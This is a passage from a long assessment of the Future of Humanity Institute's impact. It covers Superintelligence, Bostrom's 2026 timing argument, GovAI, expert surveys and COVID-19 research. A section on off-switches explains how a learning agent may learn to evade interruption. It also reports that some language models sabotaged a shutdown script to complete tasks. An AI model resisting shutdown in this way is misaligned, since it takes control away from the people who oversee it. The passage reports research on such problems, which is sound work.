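But DeepMind's founders had demanded an ethics board before *Superintelligence* came out, so a company could have such concerns without the book. Founders can also easily keep an early promise until it requires a sacrifice. Within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of the company, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return influence their decisions.

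It is also unclear whether alignment research has made AI development safer overall, because a technique that makes each system less dangerous can speed up the arrival of the next. Ough notes that Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they prefer. This method makes models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions. It also made chatbots pleasant enough for millions of people to use, which attracted the investment that now funds the AI race.

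In 2023 the British government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth had read *Superintelligence* closely and circulated a summary to friends. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, he highlighted surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The book may have helped prepare him for the post, but ChatGPT made the post necessary. The government created the taskforce a few months after ChatGPT became popular and nine years after Bostrom published the book.

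It is inconsistent to use a generous standard of causation for the effects of *Superintelligence* that one likes and a strict one for the rest. Anyone who blames the book for OpenAI must also credit it with some of the good that OpenAI did, including the alarm that ChatGPT caused among governments. Likewise, crediting the book with laboratories' safety teams means holding it partly responsible for the laboratories. Under a strict standard, the book's good and bad effects were both modest, while under a generous one its effect was very large, but nobody knows whether it was good or bad overall.

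### What critics and supporters say

Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of OpenAI's founding, wrote in 2021 that it had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by replacing an early spirit of cooperation with a contest over who would own the technology. He blamed Musk, not Bostrom, but if he is right about OpenAI, the possible harm from *Superintelligence* is much greater.

James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects instead to technology leaders who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Hao likewise treats inevitability as a myth that hides deliberate choices. Altman's email of May 2015 closely fits their description, because he decided that nobody could stop AI and proposed in the same message to build it. Bostrom had also doubted that a complete ban could work. On the critics' view,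 Bostrom's book did harm even if superintelligence never arrives, because it helped a few companies justify their power.

The temptation to exaggerate a danger to gain power is real, but this criticism does not show that the warning is false. People who sincerely believe in a danger can also gain power from it. The emails are more consistent with sincere belief, since the founders expressed the same fears to each other in private as they did in public.

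On the other side, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) credits *Superintelligence* with helping to make AI safety a serious academic field. Mark O'Connell (2026), who interviewed people in Bostrom's circle for his book *To Be a Machine*, was never convinced by their argument. But he writes in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all* that they and their ideas "are no longer remotely fringe". This is evidence of influence from someone with no wish to flatter Bostrom, but it doesn't show whether that influence made AI development safer or more dangerous.

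### Bostrom's later judgement

Bostrom does not seem to regret the warning. In 2024 he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. In an undated conversation with Max Raskin, he said it would have been better if his fears had turned out to be false, because the world would be safer, but he thought the difficulties with alignment were "an unfortunate vindication" (Raskin, *Interview with Nick Bostrom*). He was commenting on whether the book was right, which doesn't settle whether publishing it helped, because a correct warning can still make things worse.

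In early 2026 Bostrom published a working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", that surprised many of his readers. In it he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about their own survival and quality of life. Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) explains his comparison with a dangerous heart operation, which might kill a patient who will certainly die without it. He argues that ageing and disease put everyone now alive in a similar position.

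His most striking figure is easy to reproduce. He supposes that a well-aligned superintelligence could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Average life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If people now have 40 years left on average, and p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises their expected remaining life as long as:

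(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%.

Bostrom thought that waiting to launch a superintelligence could make it safer, so he did not conclude that companies should launch one at once. Suppose the risk is 20% today and 1% of people die each year. If the launch is delayed by a year, 99% of people live to see it, so the average person's chance of benefiting is 0.99 × (1 − p₁), where p₁ is the risk after the delay. This is better than the 80% chance from launching today if p₁ is below about 19.2%. A year of safety work that reduced the risk to 15% would be well worth the wait, but a year that reduced it only to 19.5% would not.

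Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste justified far longer delays than his 2026 paper does, almost entirely because it counted all the people who might exist in future, and they could still exist after a delay. The 2026 paper leaves them out. Bostrom had already considered this narrower view in 2003, and had favoured early superintelligence in 2002, so the change is less abrupt than it may look to someone who knows him only from *Superintelligence*.

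Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk, calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationist and says it shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing such risks. He also points out that Bostrom still considers extinction from a premature superintelligence substantially likely.

In interviews that year, Bostrom applied the argument to the existing race. According to a description of his May 2026 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he believes "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation" (Brapodd's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026)). He said on Joe Rogan's podcast, according to Shortform's summary, that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but he doubted that companies under so much commercial and national pressure would slow down voluntarily.

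If Bostrom's 2026 argument is correct, it changes what would count as harm from his book. Donors who care mainly about people now alive might welcome some acceleration of AI development if it did not reduce safety too much, but donors who care about all future generations would regard even a small increase in risk as a disaster. FHI mostly attracted the second kind of donor, so the argument that the book did harm remains serious by their standards.

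### What the events of 2026 can settle

AI laboratories are now racing each other, and some of the people involved want to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. The same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned in protest at the company's approach, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

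Both sides can use these events.

| What happened | As evidence of harm | As evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People worried about AI run leading laboratories | Their fear led them to build what they feared | People who worried less might otherwise be in charge |
| OpenAI paused training | It had developed dangerous systems too quickly | A company that ignored the risk might have continued |
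| Over 1,100 employees signed a statement | Many insiders think the pace is a problem | Many insiders understand the risk and will speak publicly |
| Rival executives agreed on slowing down | They helped create a race they cannot easily leave | They share enough concerns to start negotiating |

A fair comparison would need a major laboratory whose leaders had rejected Bostrom's warning. Meta comes close, since Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. If Meta took the same precautions as OpenAI and Anthropic at the same level of capability, the book would seem to have made little difference to safety. If Meta accepted much greater risks, that would suggest the book had made AI development safer. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the company with the most advanced system usually faces a new danger first.

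It would also help to see whether a company keeps to a pause when a competitor carries on. A company loses little by stopping for two weeks after an accident, and may protect its reputation. Giving up the lead for six months would be much better evidence that its leaders' beliefs affect their decisions. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. If so, executives' support for a slowdown may have little effect.

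Documents could improve the estimate of the book's role in OpenAI's founding. The trial has made public emails and corporate papers going back to 2015, as Hayden Field reported in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. A message in which a founder explained that Bostrom had changed his plans would strengthen the case for harm, while a plan for the laboratory from before the summer of 2014 would weaken it. Google's internal records might show when it would have released a chatbot without pressure from OpenAI. Later testimony deserves less weight because Musk and Altman have legal and financial reasons to describe their original motives favourably.

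It is certainly too early to judge whether *Superintelligence* made AI development safer from the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet, and even the eventual outcome would be only one piece of evidence. If the book had reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, there would still be a catastrophe one time in ten, and if it had raised the risk from 10% to 20%, things would still go well four times out of five. The founders' decisions, and what their competitors would otherwise have done, would still matter.

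## The AI governance programme and its later record as GovAI

FHI's researchers also studied what makes races between AI developers dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a winner-takes-all race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Less obviously, so can better information about everyone's progress, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether doing so would help.

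In 2017 Allan Dafoe, who had worked on war and coercion at Yale, joined FHI to study questions that a model like this cannot answer, such as which governments or companies would cut corners and what might stop them. He set up the Governance of AI Program, which Sandberg says became FHI's largest team. It took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and left Oxford in 2021.

GovAI traces its origins to a research group on the global politics of AI that started at Yale in 2016, before Dafoe moved. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, also dates it to 2016 in the annual report for 2025 (GovAI, 2026). Open Philanthropy made grants for Dafoe's own research and also paid for part of the new programme through its 2017 general support for FHI.

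By 2020 the team had nine researchers and 21 affiliates. That year it produced two major reports and 15 academic publications, by GovAI's own count. Some of these had little to do with AI, including a paper on how women's suffrage contributes to peace between democracies and two on coercion between states, both older interests of Dafoe's. These would not count for a donor who wanted research on AI.

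### Four products of the Oxford years

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) is a long set of questions in three groups, with pointers to research that might help answer them. The first group is about what AI systems might do, how soon, and how hard they will be to make safe. The second is about politics, including what governments and companies want and when they might cooperate. The third is about the institutions people would choose if they could agree. For example, someone who wants a treaty on AI needs to know whether inspectors could detect a violation (the first group), whether rival states would sign (the second), and what the treaty should require (the third).

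Sandberg writes that after the agenda and the launch of the programme, the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". The agenda may have saved newcomers months of working out where to start. Its effect is almost impossible to measure, though, because people also work on the questions it covers without having read it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of a workshop that FHI organised. Miles Brundage of FHI wrote it with 25 others, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. They looked about five years ahead and described possible attacks on computer systems, on people and property, and on politics. They concluded that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and that attacks would become better targeted and harder to trace. For example, a fraudster has to research a person before writing them a convincing email, but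 software that does both the research and the writing can send thousands of such emails.

These were expert judgements rather than measurements, but the warning about computer crime has held up well. Garfinkel mentions increasingly notable cases of AI being used in cyberattack and cyberdefence during 2025.

The 2018 report, the programme's best known, also urged AI researchers to borrow practices from computer security. In a 2020 paper from the programme, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe found a problem with this advice. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, who can then fix it, but the same may not be true of AI research. Human gullibility can't be fixed with a patch, so a paper on how to generate more persuasive fake messages might help attackers more.

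Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) examined China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ding read Chinese policy documents and compared China with the United States on hardware, data, research talent and commercial activity. China was ahead only in data, and on an index combining all four it scored 17 to the United States' 33. Ding also found that Beijing was not directing everything, because local governments and private companies pursued their own interests.

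The exact scores mean little, since they depend on the choice of measures and their weights. But the study was a useful correction at a time when many Americans treated China's progress as a reason to hurry. It is hard to point to a decision that the study changed, but if it made any of those Americans less anxious, FHI's programme was working against the kind of race that critics accuse *Superintelligence* of encouraging.

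The windfall clause was the most concrete of the four. An AI company that adopts it promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and four colleagues published the proposal in 2020. They had examined American company law and thought it would let directors make such a promise.

Suppose the world's output is $100 trillion a year, and a company promises to give away half of any profit above 1% of that. It would owe nothing on a profit of $200 billion, but on a profit of $3 trillion it would owe $1 trillion, half of the $2 trillion above the threshold. The promise costs little today because a company is unlikely ever to earn that much. But a company that did would have a very strong reason to try to avoid paying, and perhaps enough power to succeed. No leading AI company seems to have made the promise.

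GovAI says that the proposal inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together AI companies and charities. This is plausible, because Katya Klinova, who worked on the initiative, spoke at a GovAI seminar in 2021 and wrote a paper with the economist Anton Korinek, a GovAI affiliate. However, the initiative dealt mainly with how AI affects workers and did not commit any company to sharing its profits.

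### Two explanations of the exit

According to Sandberg, GovAI left the university to escape the restrictions that the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed on FHI. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, instead attributes the move to a senior job that DeepMind had offered Dafoe. Oxford told the team that he could not hold both that job and his university post, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his university post.

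These explanations are compatible. The DeepMind job explains the timing, but a team happy at Oxford might have looked for a new director instead of leaving. The announcement also mentioned that a non-profit would have much lower administrative overheads, and that most of GovAI's members already worked elsewhere. A few months later, in its review of 2021, GovAI reported that leaving had given it more flexibility in hiring and fundraising.

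GovAI had reason to be tactful in 2021, because several FHI staff who planned to help the new organisation still needed the university's approval. Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed, when he had less to lose by criticising the faculty. Neither he nor GovAI suggests that the team left for lack of money.

### Growth after Oxford

GovAI raised $3.8 million in the year it left FHI. It first operated under the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handled its administration. It did not become fully independent of this sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures, until 2024. GovAI has grown quickly since, according to its annual reports. The fellows in the table spend three months on a supervised research project.

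| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | – | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The 2024 figures come from GovAI (2025). For 2025, Garfinkel's introduction gives 74 fellows, but the chapter on training gives 81, which fits the growth rates in that chapter.

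GovAI spent $11.9 million (roughly £9 million) in 2025, about half of what FHI probably spent in nearly nineteen years. Some of the increase since 2024 went to premises and equipment rather than research. Spending on these rose by some $1.8 million, from about 10% of the total in 2024 to 20% in 2025, partly because GovAI moved from Oxford to a larger office in London. The research team grew from 11 to 17.

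The jump in applications is weak evidence that GovAI made people interested in the subject. Applications for a similar fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI were 9.5 times higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Both institutes benefited from daily news coverage of AI.

The fellowship's effect on its fellows is harder to judge. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But GovAI now accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, so its fellows would probably have done well anyway, and few people can say how much impact they would have had without it.

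GovAI's research has become more practical. Much of its work in 2024 concerned regulating AI through computing power. GovAI researchers and outside co-authors argued that governments can detect, count and deny people access to specialised chips, unlike data or algorithms, because a few companies control the chip supply. They also warned that careless use of this method could damage privacy and concentrate power.

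In 2025 Luca Righetti tried to turn tests of AI models' biological knowledge into an estimate of risk. He considered AI systems that enable another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also help them plan an attack. He estimated that such systems would raise the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085). Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain. Such a calculation is mainly useful for helping people who disagree identify which number they disagree about.

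Other work from 2025 would interest donors with no particular concern about catastrophe. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found little difference overall, which suggests that subsidies or business deals may explain American companies' interest in building in the Emirates. In a randomised trial, AI tools made people 34% to 140% more productive on most of the legal tasks tested.

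GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, take on about 100 fellows, and expand its research team by a quarter to a half in 2026. New research subjects would include the automation of AI research and the use of AI by states, including their armed forces. GovAI also expected to help companies work out how to comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Who has used the work

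GovAI describes its influence on policy mostly in terms of meetings, advice and secondments. Some of these leave a public trace.

| Work | What followed | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, 2020 | An initiative at the Partnership on AI | GovAI's own claim, with supporting contacts |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020 | A $15 million foundation for research on the subject | GovAI's own claim, and close in subject |
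| Research on regulating advanced AI | A GovAI director helped lead the drafting of an EU code | Firm for his role, unknown for the text |
| Research on safety cases, 2024 | Joint papers and a conference with the UK's AI Security Institute | Firm for the collaboration |
| Advice on companies' safety policies | Changes unknown | GovAI's own claim |

The EU code is the most important of these. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for companies that make the most capable models, and the code describes how they can meet them. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair of the drafting process, which is strong evidence that European officials valued his expertise. It doesn't show how the code would have differed without him. LawAI's director also advised the EU's AI Office on the code, so officials had other sources of advice.

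GovAI and Britain's AI Security Institute wrote together about safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already rely on them. In November 2024 they also held a conference, with about 100 participants and 51 papers, on the safety policies that AI companies had promised to write. A government institute does not have to work with an outside group, so its repeated choice of GovAI is stronger evidence of GovAI's usefulness than GovAI's own account.

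When a person holds several jobs, it can be unclear which organisation should get the credit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, thanks Robert Trager for "invaluable" advice. Trager led GovAI's international work, but he was also co-director of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which the report names first.

The companies' policies would be the best test of GovAI's influence, because GovAI has written so much about them. GovAI says it gave feedback to "some of these companies" in 2024, but doesn't name them or say what they changed. In its report on 2025, it doesn't identify any law or company policy that its research changed. A donor can be fairly confident that GovAI has access to the people who make these decisions, but has to trust that it influences what they decide.

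### Ties to laboratories and to one funder

In 2021, GovAI announced that Dafoe would continue to help lead it while working at DeepMind. A forum user called ofer objected that this created a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation, because AI regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. The user later withdrew a claim that Alphabet has a duty to maximise its share price, but the objection does not depend on that claim.

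GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. It added that most of its past work was cautious and had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". A critic could reasonably find this worrying, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be content with an institute that seldom recommended it.

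GovAI's later policy on conflicts of interest is stricter. People with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision, and those with a strong one must not offer opinions on it. GovAI accepts no donations from for-profit organisations. These rules work well for something like a ranking of laboratories by how responsible they are, but are less help with questions that nobody thinks of studying, because there is then no decision to withdraw from.

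The ban on corporate money also does not stop people who own shares in AI companies from giving. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, supported GovAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2022 a donor asked GovAI to remove the donor's name from its review of 2021. GovAI did so, and said only that the donor was a non-profit with money from outside the AI industry.

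The first advisory board had many such connections. Of its five members, Dafoe worked for DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board. The fifth was Toby Ord of FHI. By the end of 2024, Dafoe and Cotra had left, and McCauley and Toner were no longer on OpenAI's board. This was an improvement, although Open Philanthropy had also funded the institutes where Ord and Toner worked.

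Open Philanthropy has provided most of GovAI's money. By July 2022 it had given nearly $3 million, compared with just over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI considers its dependence on a few donors a weakness and planned to hire a fundraiser in 2025 to reduce it.

Some evidence suggests that these ties have not prevented criticism. In 2020, while Open Philanthropy was funding his work at Bostrom's institute, Garfinkel argued publicly that the classic case for AI risk relied on vague abstractions such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. GovAI later made him its director. In 2025 its researchers criticised companies that allow themselves weaker precautions when a competitor releases a dangerous model, and contributed to a paper arguing that companies' own tests of their models are not enough.

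The influence of the ties may show more in the range of GovAI's proposals. Audits, safety cases and codes of practice are all based on the assumption that the leading companies will keep building more powerful systems and need help to do it responsibly. None of the titles that GovAI lists for 2025 suggests a case for stopping the companies or breaking them up. Its researchers may simply think these are bad ideas. But an institute that advises the companies, hopes to place its fellows with them and writes papers with their staff has an incentive not to propose such options.

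### What FHI's donors can claim

FHI gave Dafoe a post and the authority of Oxford's name. His team worked there among people who took the long-term effects of AI seriously when most universities did not. Three of GovAI's five board members in 2025 (Ding, Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh) had worked at FHI.

FHI's donors did not fund GovAI's work after 2021, except where the same donor supported both. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists grants to GovAI worth about $15 million between December 2021 and June 2025. The work on the EU code, the joint papers with the AI Security Institute and nearly all of the fellowships date from that period, while the agenda, the report on malicious use, Ding's study and the windfall clause date from the programme's time at FHI.

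The Oxford programme was probably cheap. If it employed an average of six people for four years at £80,000 each per year, it cost about £1.9 million, around a tenth of FHI's likely total spending.

Other groups began studying the subject at about the same time. Dafoe had his group at Yale, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with FHI as a partner. Elsa Kania, at a Washington think tank, published a study of China's military plans for AI a few months before Ding's report. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 with far more money than Dafoe's team ever had.

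But several of these are poor evidence of what would have happened without FHI, because the field was small and its members often worked in each other's organisations. The Georgetown centre soon employed at least four people from GovAI's team or network. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, had led an earlier research agenda on law and the long-term future, and one of his co-authors was O'Keefe, who also worked on the windfall clause.

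Without FHI, Dafoe would probably have continued at Yale with a smaller group, and the field would still have grown quickly in 2023, when ChatGPT made governments want advice. FHI's main contribution was that some people had by then been working on the subject for six years. Garfinkel made the same point in GovAI's report on 2023, which describes that moment as one GovAI had been preparing for. Governments that needed advice within weeks could not have waited for new researchers to learn the subject.

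Crediting FHI with everything GovAI has become would still be a mistake, because GovAI's later donors could have spent their money on something else. GovAI spent about $18 million in 2024 and 2025 together. If this did as much good as $27 million would have done in the donors' next-best use, the gain is worth $9 million. If there was also a one-in-three chance that no comparable organisation would have existed without FHI, FHI's expected share is $3 million. That is slightly more than the whole Oxford programme probably cost, and it comes from only two years of GovAI's work. But if GovAI did no more good than the donors' alternatives would have done, FHI's share is zero.

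## Technical, biosecurity and policy research by citations and use

Besides producing *Superintelligence*, FHI surveyed AI experts, published technical papers on AI safety, studied measures against COVID-19 and advised governments. Academic citations and mentions by officials roughly indicate how much other people used this work, but both can mislead.

A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, perhaps to disagree with it. Citation counts also depend on the field. In 2021 a paper on COVID-19 could receive more citations in a few months than a good philosophy paper does in a decade. The most cited study with any link to FHI is almost certainly Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's work on automation, which has well over 10,000 citations on Google Scholar, but few donors worried about human extinction would have chosen to pay for it. FHI was not trying to maximise citations.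 Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

When ministers or officials mention a report, the order of events matters, because a government that promised a policy in March did not get the idea from a report published in June.

### Asking researchers when machines will overtake people

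FHI was one of the early groups to survey experts systematically about the future of AI, and Sandberg writes that it pioneered the practice. It published its first such survey in 2011, the same year that Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the results of a second FHI survey. The median estimate was an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040–2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Bostrom had already used results from this survey in *Superintelligence*.

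*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) was the third survey and became the standard one. In 2016 Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Three of the five authors, Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, had posts at FHI. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine.

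The researchers asked a smaller group a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That group's answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but the gap has persisted in every later round.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
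|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2059 date comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) by AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads and that has run the whole series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reported the 2023 results. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. The project collected those answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

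The answers to two versions of one question differ by 56 years, so neither date is reliable enough to plan around. The change over time is more informative because the organisers have kept the wording almost identical. In 2024, researchers expected machines to master all tasks in 18 years, rather than the 37 years implied by the 2016 forecast of 2061.

The median chance researchers gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But they disagreed about the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that 34% would have been most optimistic about the next five years if it sped up, and another 34% if it slowed down.

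Critics suspect that people who already fear AI are more willing to answer the surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people. Her reply is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result. She argues that the surveys disproved the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. She does not claim that the respondents are good forecasters, and her reply does not show that they are.

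The surveys are still in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, includes the 2023 result but warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts the extinction question for an audience at Harvard and compares their answers with the researchers' 5%. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. In the latest round of the survey, the response rate fell to 10%, and the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they publish less in the conferences and journals that supply the sample.

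FHI's donors deserve some of the credit for the 2016 survey and less for the work that followed. Ough writes that Grace, Evans and others at FHI began the project that became AI Impacts, but the 2017 paper already lists AI Impacts as a separate organisation. Toby Walsh also surveyed AI and robotics experts in 2017, asking almost the same question, and got median dates of 2061 and 2065, close to the 2057 median in Grace's survey. Without FHI there would still have been surveys, but perhaps not a series that asked the same questions for eight years and so showed how opinion changed.

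### Off-switches, truthfulness and AI services

Many of FHI's technical papers dealt with how to keep control of an AI system. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, is about a side effect of switching a system off while it is learning. If a robot learns by trial and error and its owner switches it off whenever it goes out in the rain, it earns less reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors or to keep its owner away from the switch. Orseau and Armstrong worked out when a system will learn as if it would not be interrupted again. One common method, Q-learning, already does this, because it judges each situation by the best action available next, not by the action a human forces on the system. They also showed how to adapt another method so that it does the same.

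No leading developer seems to use this result directly in 2026. It concerns systems that discover the off-switch through experience, whereas language models read about off-switches during training. But the problem has become more practical. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks. Armstrong had helped define the problem nine years earlier, but that definition has not led to a solution for these models.

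TruthfulQA (2021) has had much more direct use. Evans, Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton wrote 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. This was a useful warning because many developers then expected that making models larger would fix most of their faults.

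According to Ough, major developers still use TruthfulQA. It was one of the standard tests in Hugging Face's public ranking of open models until 2024, when the company replaced the whole set with harder ones. Its questions and answers are public, so models may have seen them in training. Researchers also found that simple tricks could identify the correct option in the multiple-choice version without reading the question, and Evans and colleagues released a corrected version in 2025. As of 2026, TruthfulQA is more of a routine check than a serious challenge for the best models, though five years of use is respectable for an AI benchmark. FHI shares the credit with OpenAI, where Hilton worked.

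Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the picture of AI in Bostrom's book. Drexler argued that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or designing a part, without building a single agent with its own goals. He also expected companies to prefer this arrangement because it resembles ordinary engineering. Sandberg thinks the report anticipated much of what came with large language models.

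That was a fair judgement of the first chatbots, which answered a question and then stopped. AI companies have since pushed to sell agents that pursue a task for hours with little supervision, so Drexler's expectation about what the market would prefer now looks weaker. His design advice has held up better. Engineers can still divide a dangerous job among several limited systems, and people who work on AI safety still discuss the report for this reason. FHI published it as a technical report rather than in a journal, so citation counts probably understate its readership.

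### Estimating what worked against COVID-19

FHI had a biosecurity team well before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its members attended meetings on the UN's Biological Weapons Convention, wrote about which kinds of people are most likely to misuse biotechnology, and proposed better methods of tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Gregory Lewis and David Manheim listed accidents from 1975 to 2016 that exposed people to dangerous pathogens. This work is modest and specialised, and none of it is easy to connect to a particular law.

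In early 2020 FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting project. According to Sandberg, it gave officials from several governments tailored analysis, and its website reached 10,000 users a day. He does not name the governments or say what they did with the advice. The number of users is evidence that people wanted forecasts, but many other groups were publishing them by then. The project could not then expand to the whole world because Oxford refused a grant.

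The project's most important legacy is a paper in *Science*, "Inferring the Effectiveness of Government Interventions Against COVID-19" (2021). The first author was Jan Brauner, and the last was Jan Kulveit, who had led the forecasting. They and 17 co-authors collected the dates on which 41 countries, most of them in Europe, introduced and lifted restrictions between January and May 2020. They built a statistical model that inferred infections from recorded cases and deaths, and estimated how far the reproduction number, R (the average number of people each infected person infects), fell after each measure.

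| Measure | Estimated fall in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Most non-essential face-to-face businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the other measures | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The model multiplies these effects. Starting from an R of 3, closing schools and universities reduces it to 1.86 (3 × 0.62), and limiting gatherings to ten people reduces it further to 1.08. Closing most non-essential businesses as well brings it to 0.79, so the epidemic shrinks. Adding a stay-at-home order reduces it only to 0.69. This suggested that a government might control the virus without confining everyone to their homes.

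The intervals are wide because countries introduced several measures within days of each other. Most closed schools and universities at almost the same time, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. People were also becoming more careful voluntarily, and some of the effect attributed to the law may have come from their caution. The 38% estimate describes the spring of 2020, not school closures in general. When much the same team studied Europe's second wave, they found that closing schools had a considerably smaller effect, probably because schools had adopted safety measures by then.

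Sandberg calls this one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of *Science*. He can hardly mean academic citations, because the journal has published papers with tens of thousands of them, including Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons". He may mean a ranking by attention in the news and on social media. The paper was very prominent by any measure, but it was also about a very prominent subject.

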